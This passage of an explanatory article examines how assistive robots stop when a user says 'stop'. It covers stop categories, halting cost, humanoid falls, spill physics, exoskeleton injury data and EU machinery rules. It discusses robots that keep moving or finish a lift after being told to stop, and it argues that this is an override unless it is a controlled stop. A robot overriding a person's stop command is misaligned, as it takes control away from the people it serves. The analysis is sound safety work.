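# When a Robot Is Told to Stop: Obedience, Safe Stopping and the User's Autonomy in Assistive Tasks

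## What kinds of stop can a robot make?

Assistive robots help people with the physical tasks of daily life, such as eating, dressing, standing up or carrying things. They work close to people and often hold them, so their makers build in several kinds of stop. Most of the names for these stops come from factories. *Robotics* (2025), the safety standard for industrial robots from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), has separate clauses for the emergency stop, the protective stop and the normal stop. It is written for workplaces that keep the public out and admit only working adults. In a home or a care ward, the robot may be holding the person who wants it to stop.

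Suppose a robot is helping a woman out of an armchair. Its arms are behind her back, her hips have left the seat, and her feet carry only part of her weight. She says "stop". The robot could cut the power to its motors. It could keep the motors on and hold her where she is. It could lower her back into the chair. Or it could finish the lift and then stop, on the assumption that she will be steadier upright than halfway up. Most people would accept any of the first three as stopping, and a programmer might be tempted to describe the fourth that way too.

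### Who or what triggers the stop

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the general standard on emergency stops, defines an emergency stop as a function that averts or reduces a hazard and is triggered by a single human action, typically pressing a red button. It must work at all times and take priority over everything else the machine is doing. The stop lasts until a person deliberately resets it, and the reset alone must not set the machine moving again. For example, if a feeding arm swings towards a man's eye, a carer can make an emergency stop by hitting the button on its base.

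The robot's own safety system triggers a protective stop, without a human decision, when a sensor or a limit trips. *Robots and robotic devices* (2014), ISO's safety standard for personal care robots, defines it as an interruption that allows "an orderly cessation of motion for safeguarding purposes". The trigger can be a device that detects someone's presence, as in ABB's manual for factory arms, *Protective stop and emergency stop*, or it can be contact. *Lio* (Miseikis, Caroni and colleagues, 2020) describes a care robot with an arm, already at work in several health care facilities, that has collision detection and limits on speed and force. A robot like this makes a protective stop if it brushes a visitor's shoulder and halts because the sensor tripped.

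The normal stop is the everyday kind, in which someone tells the robot to stop and it comes safely to rest, still holding whatever it was holding. For example, a user might stop a robot in the hallway to take a letter from its tray, and the robot rolls to a standstill with the tray level. According to IBF Solutions, a machine-safety firm, the new industrial standard requires the normal stop as a safety function, in line with European machinery law.

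A spoken "stop" does not fit this scheme well. ISO defines an emergency stop device as one that a person operates by hand, so saying "stop" does not trigger it. By default, the robot treats the word as an ordinary command, which calls for a normal stop. But the woman halfway out of her chair may be as frightened as someone pressing an emergency stop button, and the robot cannot tell that from the word alone.

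### What happens to the motors

Stops can also be classified in a second way, which overlaps with the first. IEC 60204-1, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts them by what happens to the power.

| Stop category | Power to the motors | Motion | Assistive example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut at once | Uncontrolled | A joint sensor fails while an arm wipes a table, and the controller cuts the power |
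| 1 | On while the machine slows, then cut | Controlled | A carer presses the button, and a feeding arm slows along its path before its motors switch off |
| 2 | On throughout | Controlled | A robot holding a cup halts when the user turns to speak, and keeps the cup level |

In the wording that Schneider Electric reproduces, a controlled stop keeps the motors powered while the machine stops, and an "uncontrolled" stop does not. The difference affects the robot's path. Universal Robots' *Glossary*, written for the company's robot arms, explains that in a category 0 stop each joint brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its programmed path, whereas in a category 1 stop it stays on that path. Schneider Electric's *Definitions*, part of its guidance on drives, warns that machines coast after the power is cut and tells people to keep out of the machine's zone until the coasting ends, which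 someone the machine is already holding cannot do.

Categories 0 and 1 bring the robot to a standstill differently, but both end with the motors off, so a brake or other mechanical device has to hold any load. Only category 2 leaves the motors on to carry the weight. In this condition, a powered hold, the robot stands still and goes on supporting a load or a person. But on the arms that Rainbow Robotics' *Stop category* describes, the controller monitors the joints during the hold and starts a category 0 stop if it detects a change of position. Such a change probably means a fault if the gripper holds a steel part, but it could mean that a person in the robot's arms has shifted her weight.

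The same name can refer to stops of different categories. Universal Robots lists the emergency stop as category 1 and the protective stop as category 2, with the position held, but its glossary also uses "protective stop" for the category 0 stop that follows a fault. ABB lets its customers configure either kind of stop as category 0 or 1. ABB's *What is a safety stop?* uses "safety stop" as another name for the protective stop and describes it as disconnecting the motors. A care home could therefore buy two robots with a "protective stop", only one of which keeps holding its load under power.

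For emergency stops, the published overview of ISO's standard lists only categories 0 and 1, not category 2. On a lifting robot built to that list, the red button could properly turn the motors off, while a spoken "stop" could keep them powered to hold the robot's position.

### Where the robot can safely come to rest

"Safe state" is the engineering term for an acceptable end to a stop. ISO defines it as a condition in which a personal care robot "does not present an impending hazard". This is too narrow for assistive work because it covers only the robot. A robot in a perfect powered hold may present no impending hazard while the woman in its arms tires and her knees begin to give way. A more useful definition would cover the robot, load and person together, and count their joint condition as safe if it can last without causing harm. The woman is in a safe state when she is back in her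 armchair with her full weight on the seat, and probably also when she is standing with both hands on a rail.

A robot can therefore be unsafe while standing still. If its current state will cause harm in two minutes, the robot may have to move to reach a safe one.

### Pausing, cancelling, undoing and letting go

People may also say "stop" when they want a pause, in which the robot stops moving but keeps the task open and continues when told. A pause normally uses a powered hold. A Rainbow arm, for example, is ready for use immediately after a category 2 stop but needs a restart after a category 0 or 1 stop. An emergency stop cannot serve as a pause because the robot must not act on a start command until someone has reset the stop.

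Cancelling removes the task from the robot's plan, but by itself it changes nothing physically. The robot can cancel the lift and still be holding the woman, with no instruction about what to do with her.

Undoing means returning to an earlier condition, for instance by lowering her into the chair. It is a new movement with its own risks, and it is not always possible. In *Physical AI*, a survey of robots that learn, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out that a failed attempt may damage an object or leave the robot unable to continue its original plan. They distinguish three responses: recovery, safe termination and human assistance. They are discussing failures of execution, and a user's "stop" is not a failure, but the distinction is useful here because a robot can end a task safely without being able to restore the earlier condition.

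Letting go is another kind of stop. A man who shouts "stop" with a robot's gripper round his wrist may want it to open, and a robot that freezes with the gripper closed would then follow his words without doing what he wanted. ISO's emergency-stop standard doesn't settle whether the robot should let go. It treats the release of trapped persons as a separate protective function, which an emergency stop must not impair. It also notes that some equipment may have to keep running through the stop, such as magnetic chucks, which hold a workpiece by magnetism. Some users can let go themselves, though the woman in the robot's arms cannot. The standard for personal care robots separates machines that fasten onto the body, such as powered suits, from machines the user can release to end the help, such as a powered walking aid.

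### How a robot stops, and whether it stops

Under the rules for emergency stops, the person at the button decides whether a robot stops, and the designer decides in advance how it stops. ISO requires a design in which the decision to stop the machine "does not require the consideration of the resultant effects", so the person does not have to work out what the machine will do next. Hazardous movement must end "in an appropriate manner, without creating additional hazards", which may include a chosen rate of deceleration, a stop category or a fixed shutdown sequence. Depending on the machine, the emergency stop may even reverse the motion if that reduces the risk of harm.

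A robot can therefore obey "stop" without becoming still at once. If it slows down, holds the woman for a moment and lowers her into the chair, it has obeyed her, even though it kept moving for several seconds after she spoke. It overrides her if it recognises the command and carries on with the task, for example by completing the lift, however smoothly. A robot that never heard the command has not overridden her, but it has failed in another way.

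Given this distinction, many arguments for disobedience are about how the robot should stop, not whether it should. If cutting the power would make the robot drop the person it is lifting, that is an excellent reason not to cut the power, but it doesn't justify finishing the lift as long as the robot can hold her or put her down. There is an argument for overriding the command only when every available way of stopping is worse than continuing, and even then it faces the objection that acting against a person's choice for her own good is paternalistic.

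One objection to letting the designer alone decide how the robot stops is that the user may care about this too. If the woman said "stop" because her shoulder is caught between the robot's arm and the chair, she wants the robot to keep perfectly still, and lowering her could make things worse. A robot that lowered her would have stopped the task as she asked, but not in the way she wanted. How to stop is therefore not a purely technical question, though it remains separate from whether to stop.

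The line between them is also blurred when a "controlled stop" lasts so long that it amounts to finishing. In an invented example, a robot whose arms rise at a modest 10 centimetres per second and slow at half a metre per second squared would brake in a fifth of a second, over one centimetre. Any movement beyond that centimetre takes the arms to a resting place that somebody chose. If the designer chose "standing upright", every "stop" during the lift completes the lift, and the user's command has no effect on what happens to her.

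But the nearest safe state can also be the goal of the task. When the woman is two centimetres short of her full height, standing upright may be the nearest safe state. One way to tell whether the robot is moving her to safety or just finishing its task is to imagine the same command at the same height while it is seating her. A robot that moves to the nearest safe state would still raise her those two centimetres, while one that finishes its task would continue to seat her. Another test is whether a second "stop" would halt the movement that followed the first. If nothing she says can interrupt that movement, it is an override rather than a controlled stop.

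### The people and the cases

More than one person may tell a robot to stop. ISO uses "user" both for the operator, whose designated job includes starting, monitoring and stopping the robot, and for the beneficiary, whom the robot helps. One person can be both, but a care home could make a nurse the operator and the resident only a beneficiary. A resident who said "stop" would then have no designated role in stopping the robot. It is clearer to keep "user" for the person the robot feeds, lifts, dresses or serves, and to name the others separately: the carer (a relative or a professional), the bystander (such as a visiting grandchild) and the remote operator (who steers or supervises the robot from elsewhere).

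At least one maker still relies on a capable person nearby. In its *Robot safety guide* for the mobile robot Stretch, Hello Robot tells owners to always be ready to stop the robot and never to run it unless an experienced user is present and attentive. Someone who needs help to eat or stand may not be able to supervise the robot alone.

Four situations will serve as test cases, and in each of them the user says "stop" partway through:

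- A lifting robot has raised a woman from her armchair, and she is off the seat but not yet on her feet.
- A mobile robot is carrying a full mug of hot soup across the kitchen to a man at the table.
- A dressing robot has drawn a jacket sleeve up as far as the user's elbow, with the arm still inside.
- A feeding robot is holding a loaded spoon a few centimetres from the user's mouth.

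## When is stopping at once dangerous?

A feeding robot that freezes with the spoon in mid-air has probably harmed nobody. A robot that brakes hard with a mug of soup, or goes limp under the woman it is lifting, may cause the kind of injury that "stop" was supposed to prevent. The harm depends on the task, the moment and the kind of stop. The term for it is halting cost: the expected harm of stopping in a given way at a given moment. In symbols,

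H(m, t) = Σ pᵢ(m, t) × hᵢ

where m is the way of stopping, t is the moment, pᵢ is the probability that the stop causes injury i, and hᵢ is how bad that injury is. Good values for these probabilities are hard to come by, but the formula makes clear that a single robot has many halting costs. A hoist that cuts its motors while the person still lies on the bed has a halting cost near zero. Half a minute later, with the person in the air, the same cut could kill.

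Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, a trade-press article on factory robots, recommends withdrawing a robot's authorisation at random points in a task and comparing its behaviour with the exit procedure its owners approved. The same test on an assistive robot, with a dummy in place of the user, would roughly show how dangerous stopping is at different points in the task.

### Losing support

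A powered hoist carries a person's whole weight in a sling. If the power fails and nothing mechanical holds the boom, the person drops. A fall of half a metre takes about a third of a second and ends at about 3 m/s, so a carer has no time to catch them. A brake or a self-locking screw prevents this, but the hoist can still hurt someone if it stops suddenly while rolling across the room, because the sling swings like a pendulum. If the hoist is moving at 0.3 m/s and the person's centre of mass is a metre below the hook, a dead stop swings them about 10 centimetres forward, enough to knock their knees against a bed frame.

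A walking exoskeleton is a powered frame that straps to the legs and moves the hips and knees of someone who cannot move them unaided. If its motors go slack, the wearer's knees buckle. If its joints lock instead, the legs stay straight while the body keeps moving forward, and the wearer falls unless a foot or a crutch lands far enough ahead. Engineers call the spot where the foot should land the capture point. In the simplest model, it lies v√(h/g) ahead of the centre of mass, where v is the forward speed, h is the height of the centre of mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². At a slow 0.4 m/s, with the centre of mass 0.9 m above the ground, this distance is 12 centimetres. A safe stop in mid-stride therefore usually includes one more step.

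### Robots that fall over

Two-legged robots have the same problem even when nobody is wearing them. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, call it the "fail-passive gap". An ordinary machine becomes safe when it loses its energy. A humanoid is safe when it is standing upright, which takes power, sensors and working software, so cutting the power makes a walking humanoid fall. Stopping too hard can also make it fall, because the jolt may be more than its balance controller can absorb. If both feet are on the floor, the robot can slow down quickly, but with one foot in the air it generally has to complete the step first, as part of a controlled stop.

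Ding and colleagues at Siemens tested this on a Unitree G1, a small humanoid, while it moved a one-inch cube between two workstations. They broke its radio link in four different ways, three times each, and it came to a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time. The results are encouraging, but twelve trials with such a light load don't show what happens when the robot is holding a person's weight in its arms.

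In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) simulated pressing the stop button at thousands of moments while a G1 robot picked up an object from a conveyor cart, carried it and put it down. When they sampled those moments evenly, between 28 and 29 percent of the stops ended in a fall or a collision. Stopping was fairly safe during steady walking. It was riskiest during picking and placing, because the stop routine moved the arms to a standard pose without regard to the surroundings, and the upper body hit things while the feet stood still. Many of the failures therefore came from a defect in one stop routine. The finding still matters for care robots, because a robot with its hands under someone's arms must not respond to "stop" by returning to a standard pose.

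A floor with more grip raised the share of unsafe stops in the simulation from 30.5 to 36.8 percent. When the robot's feet cannot slip a little, its forward motion makes it tip around their edges.

Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, trained a G1 humanoid to estimate whether it can still stop upright. If two separate estimates both indicate that it can, it brakes and stays standing. Otherwise it switches its joints to damping, which resists movement without holding a posture, and goes down. In simulation, the stopping routine alone succeeded in 96.4 percent of 179,650 attempts from unfamiliar poses and movements. It succeeded more than 94 percent of the time below 2 m/s and reached its limit at around 2 to 3 m/s. This may be because the capture point, where the robot would have to step to stop, is 80 cm ahead for a centre of mass 0.7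 m high moving at 3 m/s, which is a long step for a short robot.

In one simulated test set, the check wrongly approved only 31 of 797 stops that ended in failure, but it also rejected 1,491 of 15,364 that would have succeeded, or nearly one in ten. In those cases, the robot would have let itself fall when it could have stayed on its feet. On the real robot, Long and colleagues deliberately triggered stops near the riskiest moment of five recorded movements, and on the hardest movement 28 of 30 stops failed. They had not logged the robot's pose, so they inferred the failures from the traces of the same estimators they were testing. The hardware figures are therefore weaker evidence than the simulated ones.

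They also mention a limitation. Their system doesn't look for moments when the robot cannot stop safely but could if it first continued briefly with what it was doing. If such moments exist, they are a physical reason to delay obeying a stop command by a step or so.

### Weights, remedies and a standard for 2028

A humanoid without power "can fall over and crush you", Michele Silva of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore warned in a Wall Street Journal story carried by Mint. Some humanoids now weigh nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kg), according to the story. Their makers say they know of no humanoid that has seriously hurt or killed anyone, but the machines are only starting to enter workplaces, and one company's robots work inside a Plexiglas cage.

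Makers have proposed two main remedies for falls. Neura Robotics says that its 176-pound 4NE1 first tries to regain its balance after a fault, such as a dead knee joint, and otherwise collapses onto itself. This could spare a bystander two metres away but would do little for someone leaning on the robot. Dexmate replaces legs with a wheeled base that holds the battery and electronics, and its co-founder says the robot "will not fall". A low centre of mass makes tipping much less likely, but a robot with long arms raises its centre of mass whenever it lifts something heavy.

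Existing standards leave a gap here, which ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, is meant to fill. According to its proposal, published by Britain's standards body BSI, the standard for driverless trucks excludes machines that balance actively, the one for industrial robots leaves out the risks of moving around, and the one for personal care robots does not address industrial sites. The new standard covers robots with two legs, four legs or wheels that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. In June 2026 it was a committee draft, out for consultation. Carole Franklin of the Association for Advancing Automation, a US trade body, told ZDNet Korea that the project was approved in May 2025 and aims to publish around May 2028, a fast schedule for a standard. The German standards body DIN lists a European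 version that began in January 2026.

The draft covers only industrial workplaces and excludes exoskeletons, so it would not apply to a humanoid that helps a woman out of her armchair at home. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, found that safety standards generally lag behind the technology.

### The soup case

A robot on wheels can also do harm by stopping, and a delay of a few tenths of a second may determine whether it does. In this example, all the numbers are illustrative. The robot is carrying the mug at 1.0 m/s when someone steps into its path 0.6 m ahead and the man at the table says "stop". Stopping from speed v within distance d takes a steady deceleration of v²/2d, which here is 0.83 m/s². If the brakes take 0.2 seconds to act, the robot travels 0.2 m before it starts to slow and must stop within the remaining 0.4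 m, which takes 1.25 m/s².

A robot carrying a mug of soup can spill it by braking too hard. At a steady deceleration a, the soup's surface settles at a slope of a/g, so in a mug of radius r it rises at the front rim by r × a/g. If the radius is 4 cm and the soup sits 5 mm below the rim, it spills above about g × 0.5/4 = 1.23 m/s². The robot itself tips forward above about g × 0.15/0.9 = 1.64 m/s² if its centre of mass is 0.9 m high and 0.15 m behind the front wheels.

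| Delay before braking | Distance left | Deceleration needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 m | 0.83 m/s² | The soup stays in the mug |
| 0.12 s | 0.48 m | 1.04 m/s² | The soup stays in the mug |
| 0.20 s | 0.40 m | 1.25 m/s² | The soup spills |
| 0.27 s | 0.33 m | 1.52 m/s² | The soup spills |
| 0.30 s | 0.30 m | 1.67 m/s² | The soup spills and the robot tips |

The speed, the mug and the person's position are the same in every row, so the delay alone turns a clean stop into a spill, at about 0.19 seconds. Real delays can be shorter or longer than this. In the timing budget of Ding and colleagues, the steps between a light curtain detecting someone and the robot starting to brake take between 0.07 and 0.12 seconds in total, or 0.27 seconds if the radio link takes the maximum time allowed. A spoken "stop" would probably take longer, because the man has to say the word and the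 robot has to recognise it.

The soup rises at the front of the mug, so any spill goes towards the person the robot is braking to protect. If the robot instead brakes at 1.2 m/s² after the 0.2-second delay, it keeps the soup in the mug but touches the person at 0.2 m/s. The slow bump may well be better than a scald, unless the person is frail enough to fall.

The calculation is too optimistic because it ignores sloshing. When a robot brakes suddenly, the soup swings past its final slope, in the worst case to about twice the height. The spill threshold would then fall to about 0.61 m/s², and even the stop without any delay would spill soup. Braking more gradually reduces the sloshing but takes more distance. If its arm is quick enough, the robot could also tilt the mug backwards by about seven degrees to match the slope of the soup.

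The problem is much easier to prevent beforehand, by moving more slowly or filling the mug less. At 0.9 m/s, the stop with a 0.2-second delay requires a deceleration of only 0.96 m/s². With a full centimetre of free rim, and still ignoring sloshing, the soup would stay in the mug up to 2.45 m/s², and the robot would tip over before reaching that deceleration. Whoever filled the mug and set the speed therefore determined most of the harm from stopping before anyone said "stop".

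If the robot's gripper needs power to stay closed, an emergency stop that cuts the power will make it drop a mug it is holding, however slowly the arm is moving. A gripper that stays shut without power prevents this, but if it has closed on someone's wrist, it will stay clamped there after the stop.

### A trapped arm, a tiring posture and a pan on the stove

A robot can keep pushing after it stops moving. Suppose its arm is pressing a man's forearm against an armrest at 0.1 m/s when he shouts. The arm comes to rest a tenth of a second later, one centimetre further on. If sleeve and flesh together push back with 10 newtons per millimetre, the force on his forearm is now 100 newtons, about the weight of a 10-kilogram sack. The force remains whether the motors hold the position or the brakes lock the joints. To free him, the robot has to back off by a centimetre or let its joints go slack.

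A halt can also leave someone in a posture they cannot hold for long. The woman halfway out of her armchair is the hardest example, but a milder one occurs in dressing. If the robot stops with the sleeve at the user's elbow while she is holding her arm straight out, her shoulder has to support the arm, which takes a torque of about 10 newton-metres for a 3.5 kg arm with its centre of mass 30 cm from the joint. A healthy shoulder can manage this for a while, and most users can lower the arm. Someone with a stiff shoulder, or with the arm caught in a tight sleeve, may be in pain within seconds.

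Some dangers build up away from the robot after it stops. Suppose it has half a kilogram of frying oil at 180 °C on the stove when the user tells it to stop. If the oil absorbs one kilowatt and loses no heat, it reaches 360 °C, roughly where cooking oil can catch fire by itself, in about three minutes. A tap running at 10 litres a minute fills a plugged 15-litre sink in 90 seconds. In both cases the harm comes from leaving the process unattended, so the robot can stop moving at once and still have time to warn someone about the pan. By contrast, when a hoist drops a person, nearly all the harm happens in the first second.

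### Injury data

The US Food and Drug Administration recognises sudden stops as a hazard of exoskeletons. Its list of nine risks, cited in *Relevance of hazards in exoskeleton applications*, includes falls, premature battery failure and malfunctions such as "device stoppage". However, data on how often a stop or shutdown injures someone are scarce.

Only 36 of the 87 studies in *Systematic review on wearable lower-limb exoskeletons for gait training in neuromuscular impairments* gave any information on adverse effects, and only one reported falls. In that study, programming errors caused three people to fall, one of them while standing up. Another review, *Gait speed using powered robotic exoskeletons after spinal cord injury*, gives a different account of what seems to be the same trial. It reports that two participants fell three times between them because of programming errors, and a third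 fell more than ten times because of faulty crutches. An overhead tether caught them. Because the two accounts differ on who fell and why, nobody can use them to calculate a rate for sudden stops.

The way trials count events hides some relevant cases. *Multicentric investigation on the safety, feasibility and usability*, a trial of the ABLE exoskeleton, recorded no falls or fractures in 242 sessions. It classed events without medical consequences as "device deficiencies", separately from injuries. If an exoskeleton shut down and a therapist caught the wearer, the event would not appear among the injuries. All 15 studies in the review of gait speed used a tether, close guarding or a similar precaution, so their results may not apply to someone who is alone in the kitchen when their exoskeleton stops.

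Several serious injuries happened without a sudden stop. In *Exoskeletal-Assisted Walking in Veterans With Paralysis*, a randomised trial, two participants had fractures during their first standing and stepping without falling, though the fractures may have been there undetected beforehand. A participant in *Locomotor training using an overground robotic exoskeleton in long-term manual wheelchair users* fractured both heel bones within the first three sessions, possibly because the bones were fragile and each step loaded them heavily. For people with weak bones, continuing to walk can be more dangerous than stopping at once.

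None of this gives a rate for powered hoists or walking aids, which support people in different ways. When a powered walking frame brakes suddenly, for example, its user keeps moving and may fall forward over it.

### The harm of not stopping

Carrying on can also injure someone quickly. In the example of the trapped forearm, the force rises by another 100 newtons with every further tenth of a second. A robot that spent half a second working out the best way to stop would by then be pressing several times as hard.

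*Safe Human-Robot Collaborative Transportation via Trust-Driven Role Adaptation* (Zheng, Bujarbaruah and colleagues, 2022) compared a robot arm with and without a safe-stop mode in a carrying task. A person and the robot moved an object together towards a simulated wall that only the robot could detect. Without the safe-stop mode, the robot kept following the person's push and the object hit the wall. With it, the robot braked against the push, the object stopped short of the wall, and the pair finished the task. Nobody said "stop", and the robot had better information than the person. When a user does say "stop", the user often has the better information, because they may feel a pinched nerve or a crumb in the windpipe that the robot's sensors don't pick up. A robot that weighs the harm of stopping only against the dangers it can measure will therefore tend to underestimate the harm of continuing.

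Stopping at once does almost no harm if the robot stands firmly without power, moves slowly, supports nobody, holds nothing that can spill or drop, presses on nothing and has left nothing running. Many assistive tasks normally meet these conditions, including wiping a table, turning the pages of a book, folding towels and fetching a newspaper. Dressing also meets them when the user can lower her arm and the sleeve is loose.

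Stopping at once is almost always safe during feeding. An arm that moves at 0.1 m/s can stop within a centimetre, and the worst likely result is a drip on the user's shirt. The exception is when the spoon is already in the user's mouth. Most people can lean back from it, but someone whose head is against a headrest cannot. For that person, the robot should stop pushing at once and then draw the spoon out slowly.

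## What do safety law and standards require?

In the European Union, a robot that helps people at home or on a ward normally counts as a machine in law, so its maker has to follow the same stopping rules as the maker of a circular saw. Those rules are in Annex I of *Directive 2006/42/EC* (2006), and they set goals without prescribing designs. A maker can show that a robot meets them by following a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that the EU has listed in its Official Journal for this purpose. Standards are voluntary, but Carole Franklin of the Association for Advancing Automation told ZDNet Korea that companies have to follow them in practice once customers or regulators ask for certification.

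### The stops that a machine must have

The Directive requires a control that brings the machine "safely to a complete stop", and this control has priority over the start controls. Once someone has given a stop command, nothing may prevent the machine from stopping, and nothing it holds may fall or fly off. These last two rules also apply when the power fails, so a robot must not drop a mug because its battery has run out.

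After a normal stop, the machine has to cut the power to its motors. If the motors need to stay on "for operational reasons", the Directive provides for an operational stop, its term for a powered hold, in which the machine monitors and maintains the standstill. The Directive gives no examples of operational reasons, but keeping someone from falling is surely one.

Most machines also need at least one emergency stop device. It must stop the hazardous process "as quickly as possible, without creating additional risks", and where necessary it must trigger certain safeguard movements or allow someone to trigger them. The device only backs up other safeguards, so a maker can't leave out a force limit on the grounds that the user can press the emergency stop.

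A machine needs no emergency stop device if the device would not lessen the risk, either because it would not shorten the stopping time or because it would not make possible the special measures that the danger calls for. For example, a page-turning arm that halts within a few millimetres on an ordinary command would not stop any sooner with an emergency stop button. With a hoist, someone hanging in the sling may need to come down, and a button that only halts the boom would leave them in the air.

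The maker of a lifting robot would have a weak case for this exemption. It might argue that a person in mid-lift needs to be lowered rather than halted, but it could build a button that lowers the person. Even if the exemption applied, it would remove only the requirement for an emergency stop device. The robot would still need a normal stop, and nothing could be allowed to prevent it from stopping on command.

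### A robot with a person in its arms

These duties conflict if a carer presses the red button while the robot has the woman halfway out of her armchair. Cutting the power is probably the quickest response, but it would drop her. If the robot lowers her instead, a strict inspector could object that it has not stopped, because its arms are still moving.

The duties are compatible if stopping can include some further movement, as it can under ISO's emergency-stop standard. The Directive's wording supports this. The emergency stop must halt "the hazardous process", and must do so quickly but without creating additional risks. The Directive also provides for safeguard movements, which would make no sense if the command had to end all movement. On this reading, the robot abandons the lift immediately, holds or lowers the woman, and cuts the power once she no longer depends on it.

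The Directive mentions safeguard movements only in connection with the emergency stop, so for an ordinary stop command the maker has to rely on the word "safely". Still, it would be strange if the robot could lower the woman after an emergency stop but had to freeze after an ordinary command, so the same reading probably applies to both.

Under this reading, a maker cannot simply classify the rest of the lift as a safeguard movement. The Directive provides for such movements only "where necessary", and finishing the lift is rarely necessary if the robot can hold her or put her down.

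The Directive requires control systems to prevent hazardous situations in general, and dropping a person is clearly one. It therefore matters little whether the Directive's rule on a "piece held by the machinery" also covers a person, which lawyers could dispute because the phrase suggests an object such as a plank or a steel part.

### What changes on 20 January 2027

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) repeals and replaces the Directive on 20 January 2027, according to the consolidated text of 29 May 2026. Dealers may keep selling robots that makers lawfully placed on the market before that date. The section on stopping, including the exemptions from the emergency stop, is almost word for word the same as in the Directive, but the rules around it have changed more.

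| Subject | Directive | Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Lost wireless link | The machine must stop automatically | The failure must not lead to a hazardous situation |
| Settings that a machine changes while learning | No specific rule | No changes that could lead to a hazardous situation |
| Records of safety-related decisions | No specific rule | Software-based safety systems must allow recording, with the data kept for a year |
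| Responding to people | No specific rule | Autonomous machines must do so appropriately, where relevant |

The new rule on wireless links suits assistive robots better. If the connection drops while a remote operator is steering a lift, stopping automatically in mid-air may endanger the person, and the new wording allows the robot to lower them first. However, a remote-controlled machine that travels must still stop "automatically and immediately" if it receives a stop signal, or if no validation signal arrives within a set time.

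The Regulation's rule on learning limits how far a robot may adapt to its user. Some people say "stop" and change their minds a second later. A robot could learn to wait a second before stopping, but the Regulation forbids this change if it could lead to a hazardous situation. It must also be possible to correct a machine with "self-evolving behaviour" at all times to keep it safe, and its control system must not cause actions beyond its defined task and movement space. The maker of a lifting robot should therefore define the way back into the chair as part of the task. Otherwise the robot might exceed its limits when it lowers someone who has said "stop".

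The recorded data serve only to show that the machine complies with the Regulation, when an authority makes a reasoned request. If a lift continued after the woman said "stop", an inspector might be able to use the record to find out why, but this rule gives her no access to it.

Where relevant, makers must also adapt autonomous robots to respond to people appropriately, for instance with words or gestures, and to tell operators what they are going to do and why. While lowering the woman, a robot could announce that it is putting her back in her chair. This requirement is an ergonomic principle meant to reduce discomfort and stress, and it does not require the robot to understand speech. The robot must respond to "people" but explain its plans to "operators", the persons who install, operate, adjust, maintain, clean, repair or move the machine. A care home resident has the most reason to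 want the explanation, but she may not count as an operator if she has no control over the robot.

The Regulation's section on stopping does not apply to travelling, so separate rules cover the soup robot while it moves around. A self-propelled machine must be able to slow down, stop and brake safely under all the load, speed, ground and gradient conditions that its maker allows for. Because these conditions include load, a robot that stops in the shortest possible distance but spills hot soup on the person in front of it has arguably not braked safely. An autonomous mobile machine must also either stay inside a protected zone or detect people, animals and obstacles nearby, and only detection is practical in a kitchen.

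Such a machine may need a supervisor who monitors it remotely, but not continuously. The supervisor may only start it, stop it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. The Regulation therefore lists stopping and reaching a safe state as separate actions. A robot that has halted in front of a stove, for example, has stopped but may not be in a safe state.

Some home robots may fall outside these rules. The Regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use insofar as the EU's low-voltage or radio-equipment rules cover them, but it does not exclude electrically operated furniture. It therefore covers an armchair that tips the woman onto her feet, but the maker of a small feeding arm could try to argue that the arm is an excluded household appliance.

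### Why industrial robots have a normal stop

*The new standards for industrial robots*, an IBF Solutions article by Matthias Umbreit, who is active in ISO's robotics committee, explains why the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 made the normal stop a safety function. The change aligns the standard with the Directive and should also reduce misuse of the emergency stop. At the end of a shift, an operator needs a stop that does not release the load, and people will use the emergency stop if it is the only convenient one. The same could happen in care. A man who needs to sneeze during a meal shouldn't have to press a button that may cut the power to the feeding arm.

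The standard also sets how reliably each safety function must work, on a scale from a to e. By default, an emergency stop needs level c and a protective stop needs the stricter level d, probably because the emergency stop is a backup. A designer can use other levels only with a more thorough risk assessment.

The EU listed the standard as harmonised on 7 September 2026, so a maker who follows it can presume that an industrial robot meets the Directive's requirements on the points it covers. The Directive lapses four and a half months after the listing. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) covers industrial robot applications and robot cells, and Part 1 covers the robots themselves. The maker of a care robot can copy the normal stop from the two parts but cannot cite them as proof that the robot complies.

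### The standard for service robots

The standard that comes closest to covering care robots is ISO 13482, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014). It covers mobile servant robots, physical assistant robots and robots that carry people. ISO confirmed this edition in 2020. ISO's draft of a second edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), went out for a vote in August 2024, and the final draft was registered for formal approval in July 2025. In mid-June 2026, ISO still listed it in the approval phase, so the 2014 edition remained current.

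ISO sells the full text, and the free previews show only the titles of the clauses that matter most here. Both the 2014 edition and the draft have a clause called "Robot stopping", which the draft divides into stopping functions and braking. The 2014 edition also has a clause on "incorrect autonomous decisions and actions", but the draft drops the word "incorrect" from that title. We can't tell from these titles whether a robot may ever decide against stopping, though the 2014 edition does treat a robot's wrong decisions as a hazard.

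For most hazards, the draft's table of contents lists inherently safe design, protective measures and information for the user. For "loss of power supply or shutdown" in wearable robots, it lists only a general part and inherently safe design. If the text follows this outline, the maker of an exoskeleton would have to make a shutdown safe by design and could not simply warn the wearer about falling. The draft also has a clause titled "Moving robot in emergency situations", which could matter to someone pinned under a halted arm, but only the title is public.

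Both editions list ISO 13850, the general standard on emergency stops, and IEC 60204-1, the source of the stop categories, as indispensable references for applying them. Through these references, factory rules also apply to care robots.

The draft's scope is narrower in one way, because it drops the clauses on robots that carry people and sets no requirements for transporting them. Helping the woman to her feet beside her chair is probably not transport, but carrying her to the bathroom is. Both editions exclude medical devices, although ISO suggests in a note to the 2014 edition that its safety principles can be useful for the robots it leaves out.

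### Medical robots and hoists

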